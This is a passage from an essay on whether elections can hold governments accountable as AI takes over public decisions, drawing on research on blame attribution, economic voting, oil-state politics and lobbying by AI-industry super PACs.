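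The article's own example is less convincing. In 2003 Japan's two largest opposition parties merged, and at the next election the merged party rose from 137 seats to 177. But two small left-wing parties lost 23 seats between them, and the governing party lost only 10. The merger seems to have drawn more on existing opposition voters than on government supporters.

The country with the hypothetical ministry would score well on Powell and Whitten's index because one party governs at a time and faces one main rival. Voters at any single election know who is in charge, but the harm accumulated over three terms. The AI system's share of decisions grew by 95 percentage points, 50 under the Blues in eight years and 45 under the Reds in four. A voter who punishes the Reds, the party in office, helps return the Blues, who were responsible for more than half the change.

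### Governments that can point abroad

Some governments avoid blame because voters believe that outside forces control the result. Timothy Hellwig and David Samuels, in *Voting in open economies* (2007), studied elections in 75 countries over 27 years and found that the more a country was exposed to the world economy, the weaker the link between its economic performance and support for its government.

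A sensible voter might well behave this way. In the earlier example of the selection model, a voter should credit the government with a tenth of any unusual growth. If foreign trade and investment halved the difference governments make, that share would fall below 3%.

Voters may also stop rewarding good management. In Finland's 2011 election, the economic troubles of Portugal and Greece dominated the campaign. The governing Centre Party, whose own economic record was comparatively sound, fell from first place to fourth, while the populist True Finns rose from 5 seats to 39.

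Governments can give a similar excuse for AI. A few companies build the most capable systems, often in another country, and a minister can say that rival states will use them whatever she does. The excuse may be partly true, so voters can't ignore it. It is a much weaker excuse for the ministry's loss of qualified staff, which no foreign competitor forced on the government.

### Who failed New Orleans

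Where power is divided, officials can also blame one another. After Hurricane Katrina, voters had to judge a Republican president and a Democratic governor and mayor. Malhotra and Kuo (2008) asked 397 American adults whom they blamed, varying whether respondents saw officials' parties, their job titles or both. Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, while information about each official's responsibilities led to more principled judgements.

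*Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) reported that Republicans and Democrats changed their minds in the same direction when they learned the officials' job titles. This is encouraging because the parties' supporters generally disagree about how much the federal government should do.

Politicians also give voters explanations. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that national politicians succeeded in presenting the slow response to Hurricane Katrina as the state government's fault, although the effect depended on what people already believed. People who followed the news closely heard more of the politicians' version along with the facts, and were more likely to accept that version.

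Party loyalty seems to influence whom people hold responsible more than how well they think things went. A Blue supporter and a Red supporter might therefore agree that the ministry has got worse and still cast opposite votes. An official's job title could help them agree on whom to blame only if the job came with a relevant duty. People know that a mayor should have an evacuation plan, but no official in the ministry has the duty of making sure that enough people are able to decide claims.

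### From an effect to a name

Knowing who governs doesn't help voters much if they can't tell that a government action caused their trouble. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can trace an effect to a member of Congress only if they can perceive the effect, identify a government action that plausibly caused it, and see what their own representative contributed to that action.

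A higher petrol tax meets all three conditions. The price at the pump rises the day the tax starts, voters know Congress sets the tax, and opponents can look up who voted for it. Suppose Congress instead lets an agency set stricter standards for engines, and cars become slightly more expensive four years later. Buyers may not notice the rise among other price changes, and a representative can say she never voted for it.

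Legislators who expect blame can deliberately make a harm harder to trace to them by leaving the painful decision to an agency, avoiding a recorded vote, or putting an unpopular measure into a huge bill. The House's ten-year ban on state AI regulation, for example, was one provision in a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it. The Senate voted separately on removing the ban, so voters could find out how every senator voted on it.

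### Benefits that people do not recognise

Government action can be hard to identify even when it benefits people. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for public policy delivered through tax breaks, private firms or other channels that hide the government's part. The American mortgage interest deduction, for example, is worth as much to a homeowner as a cheque for the tax it saves, but it appears only as a smaller tax bill.

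Mettler asked 1,400 Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme, and only 43% said yes (Koch and Mettler, 2012). According to Washington Monthly's *Middle class welfare state is invisible by design* (2012), 96% said yes after she read out a list of 21 programmes, including the mortgage deduction and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

The gap was largest for benefits that arrive through the tax system or private savings accounts. Among people who had saved for college in tax-favoured accounts, 64% said they had never used a social programme, according to Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011). The share was 60% for the mortgage deduction and 53% for student loans. But LBO News' *What?* (2011) points out that 44% of people receiving Social Security, the federal pension, gave the same answer, as did 40% of those on Medicare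 and 25% of those on food stamps.

The Social Security figure complicates Mettler's explanation. Social Security payments come directly from the government every month, so their source is not hidden. Many recipients probably thought "social program" meant welfare for the poor, or felt they had paid for their own pensions. The 16-point gap between the mortgage deduction and Social Security is therefore a better guide to how much hiding a benefit's source matters than the 60% figure alone, though homeowners and pensioners also differ in other ways.

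Mettler's survey is about credit, but hiding the government's role should weaken blame as well. A homeowner who doesn't know that the government lowers her mortgage costs has no reason to punish a government that quietly stops. If a claimant learns from a private firm's website that her application has failed, she may blame the firm and never ask which minister hired it.

### Paying without noticing

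In *E-ZTAX* (2009), Amy Finkelstein studied what officials do when people are less aware of a charge. American toll roads gradually replaced cash booths with electronic collection, in which a device in the car pays the toll. In May 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at an antiques fair in Massachusetts, many of whom had driven there on a toll road that day. Drivers who paid electronically were much less aware of the toll.

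She estimated that tolls eventually became 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash booths. Drivers also reduced their driving less when tolls rose. The most telling result for elections is that toll increases became less closely tied to the electoral calendar. Officials had apparently worried that raising tolls would lose them votes, and worried less once drivers stopped paying in cash.

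Road authorities chose when to switch, so the comparison isn't an experiment, but Finkelstein considered other explanations and thought them unlikely. Higher tolls did not necessarily leave drivers worse off, because drivers no longer queued at the booths and the extra money may have paid for better roads.

The change that made claiming more convenient also made the decisions less visible. NBER's *Hidden Taxes Are Easier to Raise* explains that many economists had suspected that the nuisance of paying a tax makes it politically harder to raise. The ministry's old procedure was a nuisance too, but a claimant might deal with a caseworker who explained the decision. A quick automatic answer gives her fewer occasions to wonder who made the decision or on what grounds. The evidence on tolls suggests that a minister who expects less attention from voters will do more that they would object to,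 but tolls are easier to check than claims because a driver can still look up the price.

### When a machine makes the decision

Officials might also escape blame by saying that the computer decided. Legal scholars worry that a judge who follows an algorithm's advice can blame the algorithm if things go wrong, while a judge who overrules it will look reckless. Philosophers call it "agency laundering" when people obscure their responsibility by handing a decision to a technical system.

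Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public accepts this excuse. They gave 2,765 Americans a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed or rejected it. Participants rated how much they blamed her.

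The algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. On a scale converted to 0–100, people blamed her about 9 points more when she had followed its mistaken advice than when she had decided alone, and about 6 points more when she had overruled its correct advice. Advice from a probation officer made a similar difference. In a further sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to blame.

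People who blamed the judge for following the algorithm often thought that she should have used her own judgement. One wrote that judges "hold the office". But the researchers found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge, so added blame of this size may not affect elections.

Public agencies don't seem to escape blame easily either. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that citizens held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by an employee. But they held an organisation more responsible if it had built the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its systems rather than build them, as the ministry did.

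A Chinese experiment found the opposite on the main question. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness*, presented 1,098 citizens with errors in public decisions, and people assigned less blame when AI had made or assisted the decision. The studies differ in country, setting and kind of error, and nobody can yet say which difference explains the conflicting results. The American story is also unusually favourable to accountability, since it has one judge, one decision and one death, and the researchers have already traced the harm for the voter.

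A human subordinate may protect politicians from blame better than a machine does. Bertelli and Van Ryzin, in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, asked Americans about federal programmes such as loans to small businesses. Bad results made people less willing to vote for the politician concerned, but the effect was weaker when they knew that a particular administrator ran the programme. The ministry's remaining 400 officials could provide the same protection. If one of them had to approve each refusal with a click, claimants would have a person to be angry with, even if she had only a few seconds per case and no real chance to disagree.

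Officials may act as if an algorithm will excuse their mistakes, even if the public would reject that excuse. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that, in borderline cases, an algorithm's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. She suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended leniency. If so, the threat of blame loses some of its effect before anyone votes. The experiments on public opinion could help restore that effect, but only if judges and ministers hear about them.

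Voters may even welcome delegation to AI when the other party is in power. In 2024, researchers asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the country's main interest rate in place of the Federal Reserve. Donald Trump had first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either president's choice. Support for using AI rose when people heard that a president from the other party had appointed him. Opposition supporters would normally be the first to punish a government's mistakes. If they prefer AI to their opponents' officials, they are less likely to object when a minister hands a decision to AI.

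### Blaming the wrong cause

Voters can also trace a real harm to the wrong source. American manufacturers have almost doubled their output since the 1980s with about 30% fewer workers, so output per worker has nearly tripled. Many economists think technology explains more of the lost factory jobs than trade or immigration does. Yet when a national survey in 2016 asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

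Nicole Wu (2022) used the same survey to ask where workers at risk from automation direct their anger. She matched the occupations of 2,652 people with published estimates of how likely computers were to take over each job. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration, after she adjusted for education, income, party, nationalism and hostility to other ethnic groups. The pattern also held among people such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little foreign competition.

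Wu gives several reasons why trade and immigration attract the blame. A factory that moves to Mexico closes on a particular day, whereas machines replace workers out of public view. Politicians can also name foreigners as opponents and offer a tariff or a wall, but few want to campaign against efficiency. In 2016, Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the problem of automation, and she mentioned it only six times on her campaign website. People also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing it would be bad.

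Wu's evidence shows that the two attitudes go together, but it doesn't show that workers were anxious about automation and misdirected that anxiety. The risk scores came from experts and a statistical model, while four in five Americans expected their own jobs to exist in 50 years. Some people may have opposed trade because it had hurt their towns or because they felt insecure for other reasons. Wu's results also come from a time when hardly anyone talked about automation. By 2026 AI was a prominent election issue, so voters may now find it easier to name as a cause.

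Information alone may not correct the mistake. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat of automation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that this neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies that prepare workers for technological change. Axios's *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs. Either they did not believe the evidence, or their objections to trade and immigration never depended on jobs.

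Between 2000 and 2004, voters punished the American president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for jobs lost in other ways. The punishment was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for retraining and income support, so visible help can win back some of the lost votes. When jobs disappeared because a firm bought better software, voters were less likely to punish the president and workers were less likely to get this help.

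### The ministry under Arnold's conditions

Three harms from the hypothetical ministry show where the chain breaks.

| Condition | The home-care mistake | The stricter definition of disability | The loss of qualified staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perceptible effect | Yes, for the four hundred people who lost their care | A refused claimant sees the refusal, but not that a caseworker would once have said yes | Hardly anyone outside the ministry feels it unless the system fails |
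| An identifiable government action | The ministry admitted the error and restored the care | Small software updates and, later, yearly rule changes that the system drafted | Retirements and unfilled posts over twelve years |
| A visible contribution by someone on the ballot | The Blue minister in charge at the time | Ministers of both parties, who signed changes they had not worked out themselves | Both parties, through each year's budget |

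Only the home-care mistake comes close to meeting all three conditions. If voters punished the Blue minister for it, she would learn to avoid sudden cuts in care, but she could do that by buying a more reliable system, which would probably let the ministry dismiss more staff. Punishing an accident can therefore give ministers a reason to depend more on such systems.

The stricter definition fails first because each claimant sees only her own result. A woman whose illness comes and goes is refused in the eleventh year. To suspect the government, she would need to know how the ministry would have treated her five years earlier. If she compared herself with neighbours refused at the same time, she would find that the ministry had treated them all alike. She might reasonably conclude that she was never entitled to help.

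If the ministry kept its old rules and software, it could make the missing comparison by running each refused claim through the version from five years before. If 3% of the two million claims each year would have succeeded then but fail now, the ministry could send 60,000 people a year a letter stating that the rules had changed, when the change took effect and which minister signed it.

The comparison would work only for decisions that a rule can reproduce. If experienced caseworkers once granted claims because they recognised something the forms did not capture, the old software could not reconstruct their judgement. A government would also be unlikely to volunteer to send 60,000 letters a year with its ministers' names on them, so parliament would have to require it. Both main parties signed some of the changes, so each has a reason to vote against the requirement and little reason to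 fear that the other will campaign on it.

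## Economic voting when growth continues and people lose influence

A voter who cannot trace a harm to anyone on the ballot can still judge the government by the economy. Economic voting, the most studied form of retrospective voting, gives some protection against many harms because bad government often slows growth or raises unemployment. It may not protect against gradual loss of control, because firms and ministries that replace people with AI can raise growth while people lose influence.

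### The country's economy and the voter's own

Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, found that personal economic grievances hardly affected how people voted in American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People's judgements of how the whole economy was doing mattered much more. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), the same researchers contrasted "pocketbook" voters, who judge a government by their own finances, with "sociotropic" voters, who judge it by the nation's.

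Sociotropic voters, who judge a government by the national economy rather than their own finances, may still be self-interested. One household's income depends on promotions, illnesses and divorces, so national conditions are better evidence of how well a government manages the economy. The political scientist Gerald Kramer argued in 1983 that these differences between households also make surveys misleading. If most of them have nothing to do with the government, personal finances will seem not to affect votes, even if voters care a great deal about the part the government caused. Later research partly supports him, finding that people respond much more strongly to changes in their finances that come from government spending, such as welfare payments, than to similar changes in their earnings.

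People rarely blame the government for a loss like that of a translator whose income falls by a third because her clients now use software. She may still vote against the government if she thinks the whole economy is doing badly, but if AI is raising growth, the national figures will show the opposite.

### What a point of growth is worth

A long-running statistical model of American presidential elections relates the vote for the president's party to economic growth per person in the first nine months of the election year. An extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.67 percentage points to the party's share of the two-party vote, or roughly a million votes out of 150 million.

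Suppose national income is 100. Workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. In an ordinary year, the economy grows by 2% and workers keep their 60% share. With rapid adoption of AI, it grows by 3% but workers' share falls to 59%. The population is the same in both cases.

| | 2% growth, workers' share stays at 60% | 3% growth, workers' share falls to 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 61.2 (up 2.0%) | 60.8 (up 1.3%) |
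| Owners' income | 40.8 (up 2.0%) | 42.2 (up 5.6%) |
| Change in the governing party's vote, if voters respond to total growth | – | 0.67 points higher |
| Change in the governing party's vote, if voters respond equally strongly to workers' income alone | – | 0.48 points lower |

Workers earn less in the faster-growing economy, yet the government gains a million votes under the published coefficient. A fall of about 0.6 points in workers' share is enough to cancel what they would otherwise gain from the extra growth.

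Election results alone cannot show whether voters respond to national growth or to their own incomes, because total growth and household incomes moved in the same direction in most of the elections used to estimate the coefficient. If voters have been responding to their own incomes, growth that doesn't raise those incomes will stop winning votes.

Voters also reward growth less dependably than a single coefficient suggests. In one equation for American midterm elections, an extra point of growth in real disposable income (household income after tax, adjusted for inflation) is worth 5.3 House seats to the president's party, and an extra point of presidential approval is worth 1.2. But Morris (2026), in *Midterms are a backlash, not a referendum*, argues that which party holds power has predicted past midterms better than how well it performed. Duch and Stevenson's *The Economic Vote* (2008)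 uses 165 election surveys from 19 countries and finds that economic voting exists but varies significantly with the political context. Some researchers call the effect intermittent and small.

An analysis of more than 400 general elections offers one reason for the inconsistency. Governments lost votes when growth fell below its long-run trend but gained no significant number when growth was above trend. The proposed explanation is that some voters reward any growth while others recognise a temporary boom and dislike it, so the two groups cancel out in good times, but both punish the government in a slump.

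If that is right, governments risk losing more votes by restricting AI than they could gain by promoting it. Once an economy relies on AI systems, withdrawing them quickly could cause a slump, and voters would punish the government responsible. Even mild restrictions may lose votes. In the earlier calculation, safeguards at the hypothetical ministry saved the governing party about 0.23 percentage points of the vote. Similar safeguards across the economy, with a similar electoral benefit, would lose the party more votes than they saved if they reduced election-year growth by more than about a third of a percentage point.

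### Rewards for growth at the top

Some evidence suggests that voters reward growth even when it goes mainly to other people. In *Unequal Democracy* (2008), Bartels found that poor and middle-income Americans seemed to respond more to income growth among affluent families than to growth in incomes like their own. In 2016, Timothy Hicks, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews extended this work to 15 rich democracies. They found no sign that voters outside the richest group punished governments for rising inequality, and substantial evidence that electorates rewarded income growth concentrated at the top. This bias weakened as the share of income going to the rich increased.

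News coverage may explain part of this. In *Whose News?*, Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues analysed a large collection of American news and found that the tone of economic reporting followed the fortunes of the richest households much more closely than those of everybody else. They explain this by reporters' focus on totals such as national output, which rise and fall with top incomes in an unequal economy, so journalists need not favour the rich to produce the pattern. In the example above, a reporter would describe the year of 3% growth as the better one.

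Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck's *Inequality and Party Support* reached a more hopeful conclusion from 318 elections in established democracies. Growth and inequality both affected support for the government, and voters held left-wing and right-wing governments to account for changes in inequality. Both sets of results could be true if they capture different things, since the richest can pull away from everyone else while the gap between the middle and the poor narrows. It remains uncertain whether voters would punish a government for growth that mostly went to the owners of AI.

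The United States has already had growth that depended heavily on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's net contribution, because firms import much of the equipment and imports do not count towards national output. Meanwhile, households' real disposable income grew slowly for several quarters before early 2026. Morris reported in January that higher prices were squeezing lower-income Americans, who were spending less overall and borrowing more.

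These figures show that investment in AI can keep the national total rising while many families feel worse off, but they do not show that AI made households poorer. Morris also listed tariffs, higher unemployment and lower migration among the economy's problems, and American workers' share of business income had been falling since about 2000.

### Workers who lose and workers who gain

Earlier waves of automation show how workers vote when machines change their jobs. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied industrial robots in western Europe. A person's current job is a poor guide to her exposure, because robots may already have pushed her out of a better one. The researchers therefore used her age, sex, education and region's older job structure to estimate which occupations she would probably have had. They then factored in how easily machines could do that work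 and how fast her country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right and, to a lesser extent, the radical left.

Automation does move votes, but the parties that gained campaigned mainly on immigration and national borders. That would fit Wu's argument that workers at risk of being replaced by machines direct their anger elsewhere. A government that loses votes this way learns to be tougher on immigration but gets no signal to slow the replacement of workers or to keep people in charge of decisions.

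Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017, comparing industries that invested more in computers and software with those that invested less. Digital technology raised the pay of workers with middle and high levels of education, who made up most of the workforce. As their industries became more digital, these workers became more likely to vote and more likely to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government.

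AI could follow the same pattern at first. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may earn more and reward the government, while people whose jobs disappear are fewer and more scattered. But chatbots can do much of the office work that earlier computers made more valuable, so the lawyer may eventually lose as well. The British workers were content because they had gained, and a fall in pay would probably end their contentment. Until then, people who are gaining would tend to vote for the government in the early years, when restoring human decisions would be easiest.

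### A government that does not need its people

The argument so far assumes that voters can punish a government if they choose to. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could also weaken a government's reasons to care about voters.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that states look after people partly because states need people's work and taxes, which makes schools, roads and honest courts worth paying for. Governments also do so because they fear losing power in an election or a revolt. If AI could replace nearly all workers, only that fear would remain. The state would then live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, much as some governments live on oil revenue. Schools would no longer pay for themselves, and people without wages could no longer bargain by withholding their work.

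Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil eventually runs out, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Advanced AI might do those jobs, and surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. Countries that taxed AI heavily to support their citizens might also fall behind rivals that did not.

One proposed warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The United States is still far from such a change, since income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

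Pensioners are a difficulty for the argument. Most do not work and receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine could reply that today's workers pay for these benefits and support them partly because they expect to receive them one day. But their own account still allows that voting gives governments a reason to care about people, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

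### Testing the comparison with oil states

The idea that taxes make governments answer to citizens is old. Historians argue that English and French subjects demanded representation when their monarchs tried to raise taxes. A government funded by oil may be able to avoid such demands by taxing people lightly and buying their support. It may also use oil revenue to keep independent organisations weak or to pay for a larger security service.

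The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's level of democracy with its oil exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for income, religion and how democratic the country had been before. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

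Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from others in lasting ways that such comparisons miss. They followed each country over time, using data that began in 1800, and found no sign of a resource curse. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

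*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) re-analysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country earned $100 per person from oil in a year until 1918, so most of the two centuries of data cannot show whether oil hinders democracy. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the oil curse appeared soon afterwards. From about 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further.

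Andersen and Ross make the stronger case because their explanation accounts for both sets of results. Latin America is an exception. Its oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies than those without oil, according to work by Thad Dunning described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, Ross (2013) still finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

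The strongest finding is thus about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, whereas the worry about AI is mainly that existing democracies will stop working. The evidence on existing democracies is more reassuring. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway's institutions did not depend on oil to function, whereas AI may also replace the officials and journalists who keep watch on a government.

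The history of nationalisation suggests that oil revenue changed politics only when it reached governments. If AI companies keep most of their profits, as Western oil companies once did, the government would still need to tax wages and would be short of money if wages fell. It might then depend more on the goodwill of a few companies than on its citizens. A high tax on AI profits would prevent that, but it would also give the government the kind of income that seems to have protected dictators after 1980.

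Governments that live on oil can still provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had about $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014 and were desperately poor when their rulers took power in the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide for their people when they fear being overthrown. Neither country had competitive elections, so the comparison supports Drago and Laine's view that threats to rulers' power matter. It also suggests that working elections might replace the threat of revolt.

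### Whether taxpayers watch more closely

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether paying tax changes how citizens behave. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas income. Canvassers visited them in the three months before the 2010 election for district head. A randomly chosen half paid a simulated tax and heard about the part of the district budget that comes from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard about the part that comes from windfalls, such as oil money and transfers from the central government.

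In the dissertation version of Paler's study, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), 81% of the tax group wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of the windfall group. Everyone also received a postcard to tell the government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. Posting it took a walk of about ten minutes on average. The tax group was 6 percentage points more likely to use the card to express dissatisfaction. But the two groups returned their cards at almost the same rate (78% and 79%), and taxation did not make people more willing to contact officials or join a protest.

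Paler also told a random half of the participants how the government had actually spent its money. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government had performed worse than they had believed, and the increase was about the same in both groups. People who had heard that the money came from windfalls were just as ready to act on evidence of misuse. This is good news for a democracy funded by taxes on AI companies, since citizens may still object when money they never paid in is wasted, though they may be less likely to look for waste.

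The experiment could create only a small difference between the groups, however, because about 93% of participants' households had paid at least one tax in the previous year, so the windfall group was not living without taxes. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes a 2022 re-run of Paler's data and code as failed, although it reproduced seven of the eight claims checked. That label is too harsh, but re-running the same data cannot show whether a new experiment would find the same thing.

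Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a related experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees. They varied whether people thought about local taxes or mining fees and whether they felt the money was theirs, while keeping the budget the same size. People were more easily led to feel ownership of taxes than of mining fees, but those who knew little about the taxes they paid felt less ownership of them. A government could lose its citizens' attention even without a windfall such as mining fees, as happened when American drivers stopped noticing electronic tolls.

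In the hypothetical ministry, many claimants are already in the position Drago and Laine fear for everyone. They earn little, the state gains no revenue by treating them well, and they depend on its payments. Elections have so far protected those payments, and might do so even in an economy with few jobs, because voters respond strongly to changes in money they get directly from the government. A claimant whose monthly payment fell would notice at once and know whom to blame. A minister could keep that claimant's vote by protecting the amount while the AI system kept revising the rules about who qualifies.

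## Concentrated winners, scattered losers and the groups that raise alarms

The hypothetical ministry handles two million claims a year, so claimants would have many votes if they acted together to defend the way it decides claims. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If the group succeeds, even members who did nothing benefit, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

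Suppose four suppliers want parliament to scrap a rule that requires independent checks on the AI systems that ministries buy. Scrapping it would be worth $500 million to each supplier and would cost each of 250 million adults $12 in worse services, or $3 billion in total. A $10 million campaign can raise or lower the chance of the change passing by 5 percentage points. One supplier could pay for the whole campaign and expect $25 million in return. Citizens as a group would expect to gain $150 million from an opposing campaign, 15 times what it costs. But a citizen who gives $50 to that campaign can expect a return of about three ten-thousandths of a cent. If forty suppliers shared the same $2 billion, each would expect only $2.5 million from the campaign, and none would pay for it alone.

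Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something that others don't get, such as insurance. They can then use members' fees for lobbying. For example, people join the ministry's caseworkers' union to protect their pay and jobs, and the union can warn the public about the AI system as a by-product. The union is the group best placed to raise the alarm, but it shrinks as the harm grows. If each member pays $300 a year, a fall from 6,000 members to 400 would cut the money it has to spend from $1.8 million to $120,000.

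### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a policy depends on whether its benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. The table adds AI examples to his scheme.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: organised rivals fight, as publishers and AI companies do over copyright | Client politics: the few usually get their way, as the four suppliers might |
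| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaigner has to rouse the public, as with safety rules for AI developers | Majoritarian politics: parties compete over the policy openly, as with state pensions |

Entrepreneurial politics is the usual answer to Olson. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked the American car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress passed a car safety law the same year, partly because the company had made Nader famous.

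Wilson's scheme concerns the costs and benefits people perceive. Neighbours of a planned data centre can see what it would do to their water supply and electricity bills, which helps explain why so many towns held votes on data centres in 2026. Claimants at the ministry perceive a faster service, and they have nothing to organise against until somebody shows them a cost.

### Winning while nobody watches

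Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business influence depends heavily on how much voters care about an issue. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters understood or cared about these rules, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever parties governed. Managers had lobbyists, as well as technical knowledge that legislators lacked. Business had much less control over government policy on executive pay, which affects the same managers but which voters understand and get angry about.

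In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull disputes the idea that scattered interests are usually weak. He argues that narrow interests need to look legitimate, so they seek allies who can plausibly speak for the public. He calls these alliances of companies, campaigners and officials "legitimacy coalitions". American lenders, for instance, benefited from the support of campaigners who wanted poorer households to be able to borrow. If Trumbull is right, scattered interests can win when an organised group shares them, though that group will also influence what they win.

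### Two networks, one industry

The American midterms of November 2026 test both arguments, because two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of the money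 be spent on elections.

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and that Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Sataua cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, but the tracker covered just House and Senate races, and the networks also paid for state campaigns and other activities.

AI-industry money supports both sides. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a House Democrat, quotes a Public First leader as saying that the affiliated nonprofit has also received donations from employees of OpenAI and Google. According to the article, both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online. They disagree mainly over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

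This looks like interest-group politics in Wilson's sense. It also resembles one of Trumbull's coalitions, in which a company that would benefit from stricter rules joins campaigners who want them for everyone. The public gains an organised advocate that it could not have funded on its own. But the dispute is about how to regulate the companies that build AI, and it would hardly affect a ministry that buys an AI system and stops replacing experienced staff who leave.

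### Advertisements that left out AI

Early in the campaign, Leading the Future behaved as Culpepper would expect. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the group's plan to copy the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of running advertisements on subjects voters cared about and leaving out cryptocurrency. One of the group's committees, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas primary. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and came closest to mentioning AI when it referred to investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

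Californians in 1988 could learn from insurers' opposition to a ballot measure only if they knew about that opposition. Texans who saw the Gober advertisement would have had to find out who paid for American Mission. The campaign group Demand Progress Action has since set up a website that uses official filings to show where Leading the Future's money goes, Common Dreams reports. The site spares voters from each doing this research, which helps with Downs's problem, but they still have to hear of the site.
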